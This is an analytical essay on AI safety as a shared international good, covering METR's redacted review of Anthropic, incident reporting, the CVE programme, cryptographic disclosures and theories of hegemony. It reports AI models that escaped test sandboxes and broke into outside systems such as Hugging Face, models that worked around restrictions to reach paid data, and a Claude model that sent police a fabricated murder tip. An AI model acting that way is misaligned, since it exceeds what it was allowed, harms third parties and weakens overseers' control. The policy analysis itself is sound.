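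The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. METR estimated that the company's progress on this index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When the analysis included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. A reader with only these numbers might reasonably put the speedup at less than a factor of two.

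METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz infers that METR had a stronger case than it was free to make. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't tell how strongly it favored any one of them.

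Other limits came from the arrangement. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that it might lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions, but it kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic could veto publication of a smaller review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It redacted nothing from that review, but if a company used such a veto, the public might never learn that a review had taken place.

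### The case for secrecy and the reply

The British House of Commons committee that covers business and science asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's assessment. Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December 2026. White (2026) wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off.

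The argument has some force. If the redacted pages show which lines of research worked and which did not, a rival could skip the failures. That would narrow Anthropic's lead and could speed up a race that is worrying given METR's findings. Some information about safety work could also help malicious users. And because the company lets evaluators in voluntarily, it might admit nobody if it had to publish whatever they saw. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but prefers this report to none.

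Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied the same day. Byrne (2026) granted that there was a case for not publishing sensitive material, but pointed out that the company could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December. He also thought White's reasoning supported the worry that companies put competition ahead of public safety.

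Byrne's reply seems right, if incomplete, although every additional reader makes a leak more likely. Anthropic works with the British government's AI Security Institute, and Britain is a close American ally. If Britain's parliament still has to press for the evidence, a small country's health ministry has little chance of seeing it.

A stronger objection is that a company can withhold information that would not help a rival at all. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR had read. The central estimate there was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure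 was above two. The public version left out much of this uncertainty.

The difference mattered because Anthropic uses such estimates to decide whether it has crossed its own warning thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

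The case for secrecy is therefore good for technical details, such as how Anthropic trains its models, but much weaker for conclusions and the uncertainty around them. Anthropic alone decided what to keep secret, and it had an interest in that decision.

### Evaluations that others cannot check

A leader's verdict can be useful even to a country that has to take it on trust. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models have a serious fault, and the leader's evaluators find 80 of those faults and never raise a false alarm. If they report honestly, they pass the other 920 models, 20 of which are faulty. A country that relies on a pass faces about a 2% risk that the model has a serious fault, down from 10% without any evaluation.

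Now suppose the leader hides half the faults it finds, perhaps to protect its own companies' sales. It passes 960 models, of which 60 are faulty, so the risk is just over 6%. If it hides all of them, the risk is 10% again and the verdict is worthless. The country sees the same pass in every case, so its trust has to come from something else, such as the evaluator's record or the chance that somebody would expose a false report.

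A leader may also judge its rivals too harshly. In September 2025 the American centre published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. The US Commerce Secretary presented the results as a warning against relying on foreign AI. The government had an interest in that conclusion, but anyone can download the DeepSeek models, so a sceptical country could repeat much of the evaluation.

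Other countries can benefit from a leader's evaluation, even if they don't trust the leader, as long as they can repeat it. At present, this is mostly limited to models that anyone can download. For unreleased American models, other countries would need an independent evaluator to examine the evidence for them.

That evaluator would need to see everything the company's own staff see, including unpublished material. Its funding and choice of work would also need to be independent of the company. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse to accredit evaluators, fund them and protect their independence. METR has shown that outsiders can criticize a company that gives them access. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a survey with too small a sample. Still, an evaluator is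 not fully independent if it can lose its access for an unwelcome finding.

Countries would also have to know that the model they use is the one the evaluator tested. A developer can compute a short fingerprint from a model's weights, and the fingerprint changes if anyone alters even a single number. A hospital that runs the model on its own computers could compare its copy's fingerprint with that of the tested model, but one that uses the model over the internet would need an inspector or special hardware in the developer's data centre.

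Letting every interested government examine the evidence would be risky. If each has a 3% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 26% with ten governments and 78% with fifty. A small team of inspectors working for all fifty would be much safer, and the governments would share one well-founded verdict. The international network could appoint such a team, since it already includes countries with and without frontier developers. The network would need a different mandate, because its members now mainly compare methods. Either the developers or the US government would also have to give the team access.

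A leading AI state would give up less by admitting such inspectors than by publishing the evidence. Countries without a frontier developer cannot easily use what they learn to catch up, so the relative-gains objection is weak for them. It remains strong for China, which would have to send its own inspectors or rely on the findings of a network it does not belong to.

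## Incident information as a shared good

Evaluators can find only the faults they test for. Other faults are discovered when something goes wrong, often inside a company that would prefer to keep the incident private. A rich state can pay for research and testing, but it cannot buy reports of accidents it doesn't know about, so it has to persuade or compel the people who know about them to report them.

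### Incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of some of its models. The models escaped from the closed environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. According to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), the models had correctly inferred that the answer to the test was there.

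In a near miss, something goes wrong but does little or no harm. On 18 July 2026, one of Anthropic's Claude models invented a tip about an unsolved murder and sent it to the Philadelphia police through their website. The site's records listed the tip as spam, so no investigator saw it. A vulnerability is a weakness that could lead to harm, whether or not it already has. It can be in an AI system or in something an AI system has examined, such as the cryptography in which Anthropic and OpenAI reported weaknesses in December 2026.

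A useful report identifies the model and explains what its developer asked it to do, which tools and safeguards it had, what it did, how long it took anyone to notice, and what has changed since. For example, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had forbidden the model to open or use accounts, buy anything, enter personal data or send anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Another developer could check its own instructions for the same gap in a few minutes.

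### Why developers keep quiet

A developer that reports an incident may face embarrassment, lawsuits and questions from regulators, and its rivals may learn how it works. Suppose this harm amounts to 10 units, and the report is worth 2 units to each of 30 other developers and governments, or 60 in all. The developer itself gains almost nothing from the report because it already knows what happened. Incident reporting therefore doesn't fit Olson's model of a privileged group, in which one member benefits enough to provide the good alone. Even a very large developer would get hardly any of the benefit of its own report.

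A state can change this calculation by fining developers more than 10 for staying silent, or by protecting those who report so that their cost of reporting falls close to zero. Either way, the state supplies the rules and a place to send reports, but the information still comes from private companies.

Some organizations report incidents anyway. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published an account of its own tests of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its standard practice at the time.

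OpenAI could hardly have kept its break-in secret, because Hugging Face had detected it. Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had also broken into outside systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the two affected organizations Anthropic could reach had not noticed. When an affected organization does not notice a break-in, others learn of it only if the developer looks for it and chooses to disclose it.

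Incidents can also be hard to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three break-ins. That search missed a fourth, from January, which staff found in August while assembling transcripts for an outside review by METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

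### What pooling adds and what it risks

A single report may look like a fluke. Suppose ten developers each suffer a certain kind of failure once every two years on average, and investigators need three examples within a year to recognize a pattern. If the failures are independent, a developer that sees only its own has a 1.4% chance of reaching three in a given year. If all ten pool their reports, the chance is 88%. (The number of failures follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean of 0.5 for one developer and 5 for ten.)

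All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. Any other developer using the same partner would have wanted to know about the mistake. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and they want shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI.

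Some details help attackers more than defenders. If a report explains how to trick a model into giving advice on pathogens, anyone can follow it until the developers have fixed the fault. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic left out the names of the organizations whose websites its models had misused, because the organizations had asked it to and because naming them could have exposed weaknesses in their systems. For the same reasons, it described each case in less detail than it otherwise would have, which also limited what other developers could learn.

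### Confidential reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead, and the FAA paid for it.

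A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts may call with questions. They then remove identifying details, return the part of the form that has the person's name, and add the account to a public database. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it normally doesn't penalize a person who reported it to NASA within ten days, as long as the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident. This gives people a private reason to report, which the developer in the example lacked. NASA has received more than two million reports.

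Foreign airlines can read the American database, but Britain, Canada, Japan and other countries also run their own confidential reporting systems. The United States supplied a method that others could copy, and a cut in American funding would not end confidential reporting elsewhere.

The method would need changes to work for AI. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but so few companies build frontier models that readers could often guess which one had filed an anonymous report. The person who made the mistake may also be unaware of it, since the evidence is in a company's logs. Protecting companies would therefore matter at least as much as protecting individual engineers.

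### One catalogue and one paymaster

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each publicly known software flaw a number. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, started it in 1999 because security companies were using different names for the same flaws. Several hundred organizations in about forty countries now assign the numbers. If a bank's scanner finds CVE-2014-0160 on a server, its staff can look up the number, learn that the flaw is Heartbleed, and install the right update.

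The US government has paid for the central programme, and the rest of the world has used it for free. This fits Olson's idea of a privileged group quite well, because the United States has so many computers to protect that the catalogue is worth its modest price even if no other government contributes.

On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the board of the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which catalogues software flaws, that its contract to run the programme would expire the next day. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which funds the work, extended the contract by eleven months at the last moment. The United States could easily afford the catalogue and still needed it, but the expiring contract almost cut off the supply. Other countries that relied on the catalogue had no say over the contract.

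Within a day, several members of the board announced a CVE Foundation, a non-profit meant to end the catalogue's dependence on one government. A Luxembourg cybersecurity centre started GCVE, a system in which organizations can issue numbers without a central authority. In May the European Union opened its own database, which a 2022 law had already required. China had run national databases for years. The European systems supplement CVE and use its numbers alongside their own, but if the systems stopped using common numbers, one flaw could again have several names.

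CVE continued after the eleven-month extension ended, and CISA remains in charge of it. In June 2026, DiMolfetta reported a plan to write the agency's role into law through the annual defence bill (*Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, 2026). Officials were concerned that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt (DiMolfetta, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026).

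The CVE program may need to adapt quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that new AI models have raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. In September, CISA published a plan for better data, but *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that experts were sceptical, partly because the agency had not released the baseline figures needed to measure improvement.

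The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme is the closest test of relying on one state for security information, and the result is mixed. American funding gave the world a common catalogue of software vulnerabilities for a quarter of a century. Alternatives make a sudden shutdown of CVE less dangerous, but two of them, the CVE Foundation and GCVE, appeared only after CVE had nearly lost its funding.

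### Where AI reports go

Public collections record AI incidents, and some newer laws require reporting them to officials. But AI has no equivalent of CVE, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities, or of NASA's incident reporting system for pilots.

| Channel | Who reports | What they report | To whom, and how soon | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone; editors also use news stories | Harms and near misses | A non-profit project, with no deadline | Everyone |
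| OECD monitor | Nobody; software collects news stories | Incidents and hazards | No reporting duty | Everyone |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, without undue delay | Officials bound by confidentiality |
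| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "Critical safety incidents", such as loss of control that causes injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; another authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Officials; the public gets an anonymized annual summary from 2027 |

The EU also has a voluntary code, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, with reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days depending on the harm. The AI Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure.

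The public collections contain mostly what journalists have uncovered, so they are weakest on incidents that only the developer has noticed. The legal reporting duties cover some of these incidents, but the reports go to officials in Brussels and Sacramento, so for other governments they are at best a club good. A health ministry in Nairobi, for example, has no right to read them, even if its hospitals use the model involved.

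Both laws focus on serious harm. California's also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely. But neither requires developers to report ordinary near misses, which make up much of what NASA learns from pilots. The false murder tip injured nobody, so Anthropic probably had no duty to report it under either law. These duties come from the EU and a single American state, and Congress has passed nothing comparable.

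### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic published its account of the tip on 9 October 2026. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had been inventing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. In other cases, Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic considered the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

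Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police received the tip on 18 July but did not know that an AI model had written it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The incident became public two days after that. Anthropic had also briefed the White House on the cases that involved American government websites and had notified each agency.

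The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and the complaint seems fair. If the tip had reached a detective, they could have spent those weeks looking for a witness who did not exist. Part of the delay may have been due to slow detection rather than reluctance to report, but a developer that lets its models act on public websites can reasonably be expected to monitor them. The developer also had no security reason to delay telling the police, because they could do nothing dangerous with the information.

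For everyone else, the October report was close to a public good. Foreign developers and governments could read it for free, at the same time as American ones. No state had to pay for it or force Anthropic to publish. But Anthropic alone decided what to include and when to publish, and a company under more financial pressure might have published nothing.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December

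In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

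| When | Who learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| In the months before December | Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI | The weaknesses and how to find them |
| Promptly afterwards | The US government | The weaknesses |
| By 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | That the discovery was new and valid, and concerned algorithms in use |
| 2 December | Everyone | That AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use |
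| 5 December | Everyone | Which companies had made them, and that newer standards were unaffected |
| No date announced | Everyone | The algorithms and the methods |

According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), Britain learned of the encryption weaknesses from its American partner through classified channels. The UK cyber agency's chief technology officer would not name the algorithms, and referred reporters to the US National Security Agency (NSA) for questions about who had found the weaknesses. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the NSA's 2 December call for faster upgrades.

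Staged disclosure is normal practice in computer security. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, the maker prepares a repair, and then they publish. *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (Jamison, 2026) describes guidance on running disclosure programmes that American agencies and partners from Japan, Britain and the Netherlands issued in July 2026. The method works if defenders can finish the repair before attackers find the flaw themselves.

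Suppose publishing the details of a flaw would make everyone replace the affected systems within 6 months, but attackers could exploit it throughout that time. If the finders keep the details secret and only urge people to hurry, replacement takes 12 months, but attackers have to discover the flaw on their own. If attackers have a 5% chance of discovering it each month, the systems are exposed for a little over 3 months on average, so secrecy is safer. If the chance is 20%, the average is a little over 8 months, so publication is safer. The two policies are about equally safe at 11%.

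Nobody can know the true figure, but two companies made their discoveries separately in recent months, so others may not be far behind. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged this when they pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones. This is a reason to warn people quickly rather than count on a long period of secrecy.

One argument for withholding the methods is that people can act on the warning without knowing what is wrong with the old systems. They can switch to the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. Anthropic has also been more open when the danger was lower. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on a proposed signature scheme and another on a reduced version of a common cipher, neither of which affected any system in use.

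People outside the circle had very little information. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information, while the NSA and two other federal bodies reported no immediate and widespread threat in a joint statement. Even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), and the price of Bitcoin plunged. Bitcoin's signatures depend on elliptic-curve mathematics, and the companies have not said whether the weaknesses affect it. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) complains that such knowledge is becoming the "private holding" of two laboratories and the officials they consult.

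Those officials may have heard something more alarming than the public did. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays an Axios report that the companies gave the NSA this warning. The warning is consistent with the public assurance that there was no immediate threat, but it would help other governments decide how fast to act. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own systems by mid-2027, while Britain has kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. A government that doesn't know the algorithms or the cost of an attack cannot tell which timetable makes more sense.

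Foreign governments also have reason to be uneasy that the NSA heard first. The agency protects American networks, but it also breaks foreign codes, and it could in principle exploit a weakness while other countries were still replacing their systems. There is no public evidence that it has done so. Western companies have raised the same worry about China, which since 2021 has required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to the government within two days. In 2022 Microsoft linked that rule to Chinese hackers' growing use of flaws that defenders did not yet know about.

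Anthropic and OpenAI could answer part of the complaint by setting a date for publishing the details, as people who find software flaws often do. Naming the algorithms to every government sooner would help governments decide what to replace first, but a leak would show attackers where to look. The NSA has partly avoided this problem. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), it published guidance telling operators of sensitive American networks to remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that websites use widely. Other countries can follow the same guidance, although they have to take the reasons on trust.

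## Whether hegemony is leadership or domination

A foreign government that follows the NSA's guidance on encryption without knowing the reasons is treating the United States as a leader. It could also conclude that a stronger country knows something important and is rationing it. Kindleberger discussed this difference between leadership and dominance in *Dominance and Leadership in the International Economy* (1981). He took his idea of dominance from the French economist François Perroux, who held that one country dominates another if the second has to take account of what the first does, while the first can ignore the second. For Kindleberger, leadership meant taking responsibility for a public good, as opposed to exploiting followers.

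By Perroux's definition, the United States already dominates most countries in AI. A foreign health ministry that uses American models has to plan around Washington's decisions, while Washington can ignore the ministry. This asymmetry follows from the difference in size and does not show exploitation. A dominant country can still lead, depending on how it uses its position.

Kindleberger worried less about domination than about free riders waiting for someone else to lead. Reich and Lebow (2017) note in *Influence and Hegemony* that he never used the word "hegemony" in his 1973 account of leadership and later railed against it. But his objection to the word does not answer the charge that dominant states exploit their followers and call it leadership.

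### When the hegemon makes others pay

Snidal's *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (1985) distinguishes benevolent and coercive versions of the theory. The two can lead to the same amount of the public good but very different gains.

Take the earlier safety programme, which costs 100 and brings the leader 120 and nineteen other states 80 between them.

| Who pays the 100 | Leader's net gain | Other states' net gain |
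|---|---|---|
| The leader pays it all | 20 | 80 |
| The others pay 40 | 60 | 40 |
| The others pay it all | 120 | −20 |

The world gains 100 in every row. When the others pay 40, the leader has coerced them, but they are still better off than without the programme. *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* (Lanoszka, 2011) makes this point about Gilpin's version of the theory, in which the hegemon acts rather like a government that taxes weaker states. Many taxpayers are content to pay as long as everyone else has to. Each of the nineteen states might likewise welcome a leader that stopped the other eighteen from free riding.

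Snidal replied to Gilpin by asking why a hegemon with this power would use it only to pay for public goods. A state that can collect 40 may be able to collect 100, or take something unrelated to safety, so the theory needs some reason why the hegemon would stop.

Olson points out that a leader would hurt itself by withholding a public good, which limits its ability to coerce others unless it has a threat that harms it less. If the good is published research, the leader has to threaten something else, such as trade. Access to a frontier model is a club good, so the leader can coerce one country by refusing it access while still serving the rest.

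Benevolent and coercive hegemony also depend on different kinds of size. According to Lanoszka, Snidal tied benevolence to absolute size, because a large enough state benefits enough from the good to pay for it, and coercion to relative size, because a state much larger than others can compel them. The United States could be too close to China in AI to coerce it but strong enough to coerce nearly everyone else.

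If a hegemon takes more than it gives, other states may do better as it declines. Snidal used simple models to show that decline can leave the world as a whole better off and distribute the gains more fairly, if the remaining states can cooperate. In Broner and colleagues' model, too, some countries gain and others lose when several powers replace a single hegemon.

### What the benign reading assumes

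The claim that a hegemon is a leader combines four narrower claims:

1. Other states want the good.
2. They gain from the arrangement on balance.
3. The leader bears the cost, or most of it.
4. The other states accept the arrangement freely.

A state that wants safer AI can still lose overall if it has to give up too much in return. It can also benefit from an arrangement that it could not realistically refuse. Whether it benefits depends on the alternative used for comparison, since a state may be better off than if the leader had done no safety work but worse off than if nobody had built the dangerous system.

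The list does not include the leader's motives. A selfish hegemon can still benefit everyone, and *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers* (Hausken and Plümper, 1996) describes how public goods may come about as a by-product of a hegemon's pursuit of its own gains. The United States wanted a polio vaccine for Americans, and the rest of the world got one too. Selfish supply meets Kindleberger's standard if the other states gain and the supplier does not exploit them. It is less dependable when the hegemon's interests diverge from those of other states, as they do over tropical diseases.

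### Power over other countries' choices

Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, distinguished relational power, the ability to make somebody do what they otherwise would not, from structural power, the ability to shape the framework in which they choose. She considered structural power more important, even though it does not look like pressure. A state or company gets it by controlling security, production, credit or knowledge. One of her examples was a parent who promises a child a bicycle for studying hard. The child can still go out to play, but the parent, who controls the family budget, has changed the choice so that playing may mean losing the bicycle.

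Oil companies had similar power over oil-producing states in the 1950s and 1960s. A government could refuse to let them drill, but it had no other source of income on that scale. Expelling them was even more damaging, as Iran discovered after 1951.

Strange used the idea to dispute claims of American decline. In 1987 she called lost hegemony a "myth". *A Really Big Question* reports that Keohane eventually conceded the point and said he should have listened to her earlier. Strange thought the United States had kept its power but changed its mind about how to use it.

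In AI, structural power includes a large say over what counts as safe. A country whose main worries differ from those of the government institutes can read their findings, but it did not choose the questions they study. Strange also complained that American scholars tended to assume that any set of international rules was better than none, which put order ahead of justice and freedom. It is tempting to assume the same about rules for AI safety, because almost nobody opposes AI safety.

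Strange accepted that structural power can widen choices as well as narrow them. Free testing software, for example, lets the health ministry do something it could not do before. Any large supplier changes what others can choose, so structural power alone does not show that the supplier dominates them. Stronger evidence would be that the supplier has made other choices harder, for instance by designing standards that only its own companies can easily meet.

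Robert Cox, a Canadian scholar who had spent much of his career at the International Labour Organization, went further. He took his idea of hegemony from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who had asked why workers in much of Europe had not followed Russia into revolution. Gramsci answered that the ruling classes governed largely by consent and kept force in reserve. Churches, schools and newspapers spread the ruling classes' values until most people regarded them as common sense.

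In *Gramsci, Hegemony and International Relations* (1983), Cox applied Gramsci's concept of hegemony to world order. He argued that a dominant state presents an order that suits its leading classes as one that benefits everybody. International organizations help by making the rules look neutral, recruiting talented people from poorer countries and absorbing ideas that might otherwise challenge the order. Gramsci called this kind of absorption *trasformismo*.

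Blomquist and colleagues raise a related concern about AI without using Cox's theory. They warn that safety requirements could hinder the use of AI against poverty and perpetuate old inequalities between countries. A rule that every hospital must use a model with costly certification might look neutral in Washington but make AI unaffordable for a clinic in Malawi.

The best reply to Cox is that some interests look universal because they are. If people lost control of a powerful AI system, Kenyans would be in as much danger as Americans. The Chinese scientists who signed the Venice statement had no obvious stake in American leadership, yet they described the danger in the same terms as their Western colleagues. Cox's suspicion is more useful on the question of who should control the remedy, where there is no such agreement.

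His theory is hard to test. When the international network tested models in ten languages, it may have been responding to countries outside the centre or just absorbing their complaints. If refusal is evidence of domination and agreement is evidence of manufactured consent, nothing a hegemon does could count in its favour. One can at least check whether the weaker members ever changed a decision that the strongest member cared about.

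### Dependence as leverage

A hegemon can also attract other countries with a useful service and exploit their dependence later. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how this works in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Networks such as banking and the internet tend to concentrate on a few hubs, because everyone wants to connect where everyone else already is. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect.

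Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks around the world. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, after American pressure, the European Union required SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. After the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement and restored its sanctions, Britain, France and Germany set up their own channel for trade with Iran, which completed one transaction and closed in 2023.

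A frontier model that runs in its developer's data centres could work in both ways. The developer can usually see what users ask, and a government with authority over it may be able to demand that information or order the developer to cut users off.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The executive order on model testing from the same month disclaims any licensing requirement, but a Lawfare analysis in October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concluded that the United States now has one in practice.

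The episode shows that the American government can make a frontier model unavailable at short notice, even though a private company owns it. During those nineteen days, a hospital that had built the model into its work would have had to find a replacement. The ministry's results from its 500 test cases would not have applied to the replacement, so the ministry would have had to run the cases again or accept the risk of a model it had not tested.

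The episode does not show that Washington uses this power to extract concessions. The order applied to an American company, and as far as is publicly known, Washington asked foreign governments for nothing in return for restoring access. The order also concerned the models rather than the safety goods. American export rules generally exempt published research, so the controls threaten access to models much more than access to published findings.

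The withdrawal could count as leadership if the models were dangerous, because it protected people in every country at some cost to an American company. If the aim was to keep a useful technology from foreigners, it was exclusion. The two motives can coexist. Foreign users cannot check the government's standards while its testing framework stays secret.

This kind of leverage weakens with use, because each withdrawal gives customers a reason to keep a second supplier. They can turn to the Chinese developers whose models anyone can download, and Washington cannot switch off a copy that already runs on a hospital's own computers. Leaving is therefore easier in AI than it was in banking, although customers fall some months behind. A leader that wanted to keep its influence would have reason to use this power rarely, and perhaps to limit it in writing.

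### Hegemons that bind themselves

John Ikenberry, a political scientist at Princeton, argues that the United States did limit itself after 1945. In *After Victory* (2001), he describes how it passed up chances to exploit weaker countries and built institutions that gave them a say and restricted its own freedom of action. It had selfish reasons for this. Weaker states cooperate more willingly with a strong country that has accepted limits, and the rules a country writes at the height of its power may keep serving its interests after that power fades.

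This answers Snidal's question about why a hegemon would stop at public goods: it has promised to, and it would lose the cooperation of others if it broke the promise. But the promise restrains the hegemon only to the extent that losing this cooperation would hurt it. Lanoszka cites American conduct in Latin America and Southeast Asia during the Cold War as evidence that self-restraint had limits. More recently, the United States disabled the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which it had helped to create, by refusing to agree to appointments. The body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

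Ikenberry's defence also relies on the consent of weaker states, but Lanoszka doubts that anyone can measure consent when power is so unequal. A small country that agrees because it sees no alternative may look the same as one that agrees because it likes the terms. Lanoszka borrows a different test from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Pettit says that a kind master who never interferes with his slave still dominates him, because the master could interfere whenever he chose and the slave could not stop him.

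By the same test, a state can use pressure without dominating anyone. Western European governments wanted American protection in the early Cold War and had some control over its terms, even though Washington sometimes pressured them. The Soviet Union's allies in Eastern Europe depended on Moscow's goodwill to survive, and Moscow's occasional generosity did not change that.

By Pettit's test, foreign users were still dependent after the models returned on 1 July. They were glad to have them back, but they had no more say over the return than over the withdrawal in June. A rule could reduce this dependence. The United States might promise in writing to give foreign hospitals notice before a withdrawal, to state its reasons to an independent panel, and to keep essential services running unless the model itself was the danger. It would still be far more powerful than its customers, but it could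 no longer cut them off on a whim without breaking a public commitment.

### When the supplier also creates the danger

The objections so far concern how a supplier treats the people it helps. AI raises another objection, because the states best placed to supply safety also host the companies that make much of it necessary, which was not true of the United States and polio.

In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, the American sociologist and historian Charles Tilly (1985) compares the states of early modern Europe with protection rackets. He defines a racketeer as "someone who creates a threat and then charges for its reduction". A legitimate protector shields people from a danger it has little control over, preferably for no more than its competitors charge. Tilly thought that governments often qualified as racketeers, because the wars they protected their subjects from were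 imaginary or resulted from their own actions.

He took his measure of the charge from Frederic Lane, a historian of Venice. If a prince can protect his subjects for 50 and collects 75 in taxes, the extra 25 is tribute. Lane expected a government controlled by its citizens to keep tribute low, and a king who ruled for himself to take as much as he could. Foreign users of American AI do not control the American government, so on Lane's reasoning they cannot count on it to keep tribute low.

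Tilly admitted that his essay offered an analogy with hardly any evidence, and the analogy only partly fits AI. The leading companies do create danger, as the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere showed. The victims would have been safer if the companies had run their tests more carefully.

The charge is harder to find. Published safety research is free, and so was the companies' warning about weak cryptography. The nearest thing to a protection business is the sale of AI for defence against attacks that AI makes easier. OpenAI's $1 billion programme for operators of essential services belongs to this market, but the company subsidizes it, and attackers can use other companies' models. If American experts would help a government with a danger from American models only after it adopted American standards or refused Chinese equipment, that condition would also be a charge, though not a monetary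 one.

Another difference is that an AI disaster could harm Americans as much as anyone, whereas a gangster does not live in the shop he threatens to burn down. Developers also do not create risks in order to sell protection from them. Most of what they do looks more like negligence than extortion, and they are more like a factory that pollutes a river and later installs a filter.

### Cleaning up and giving

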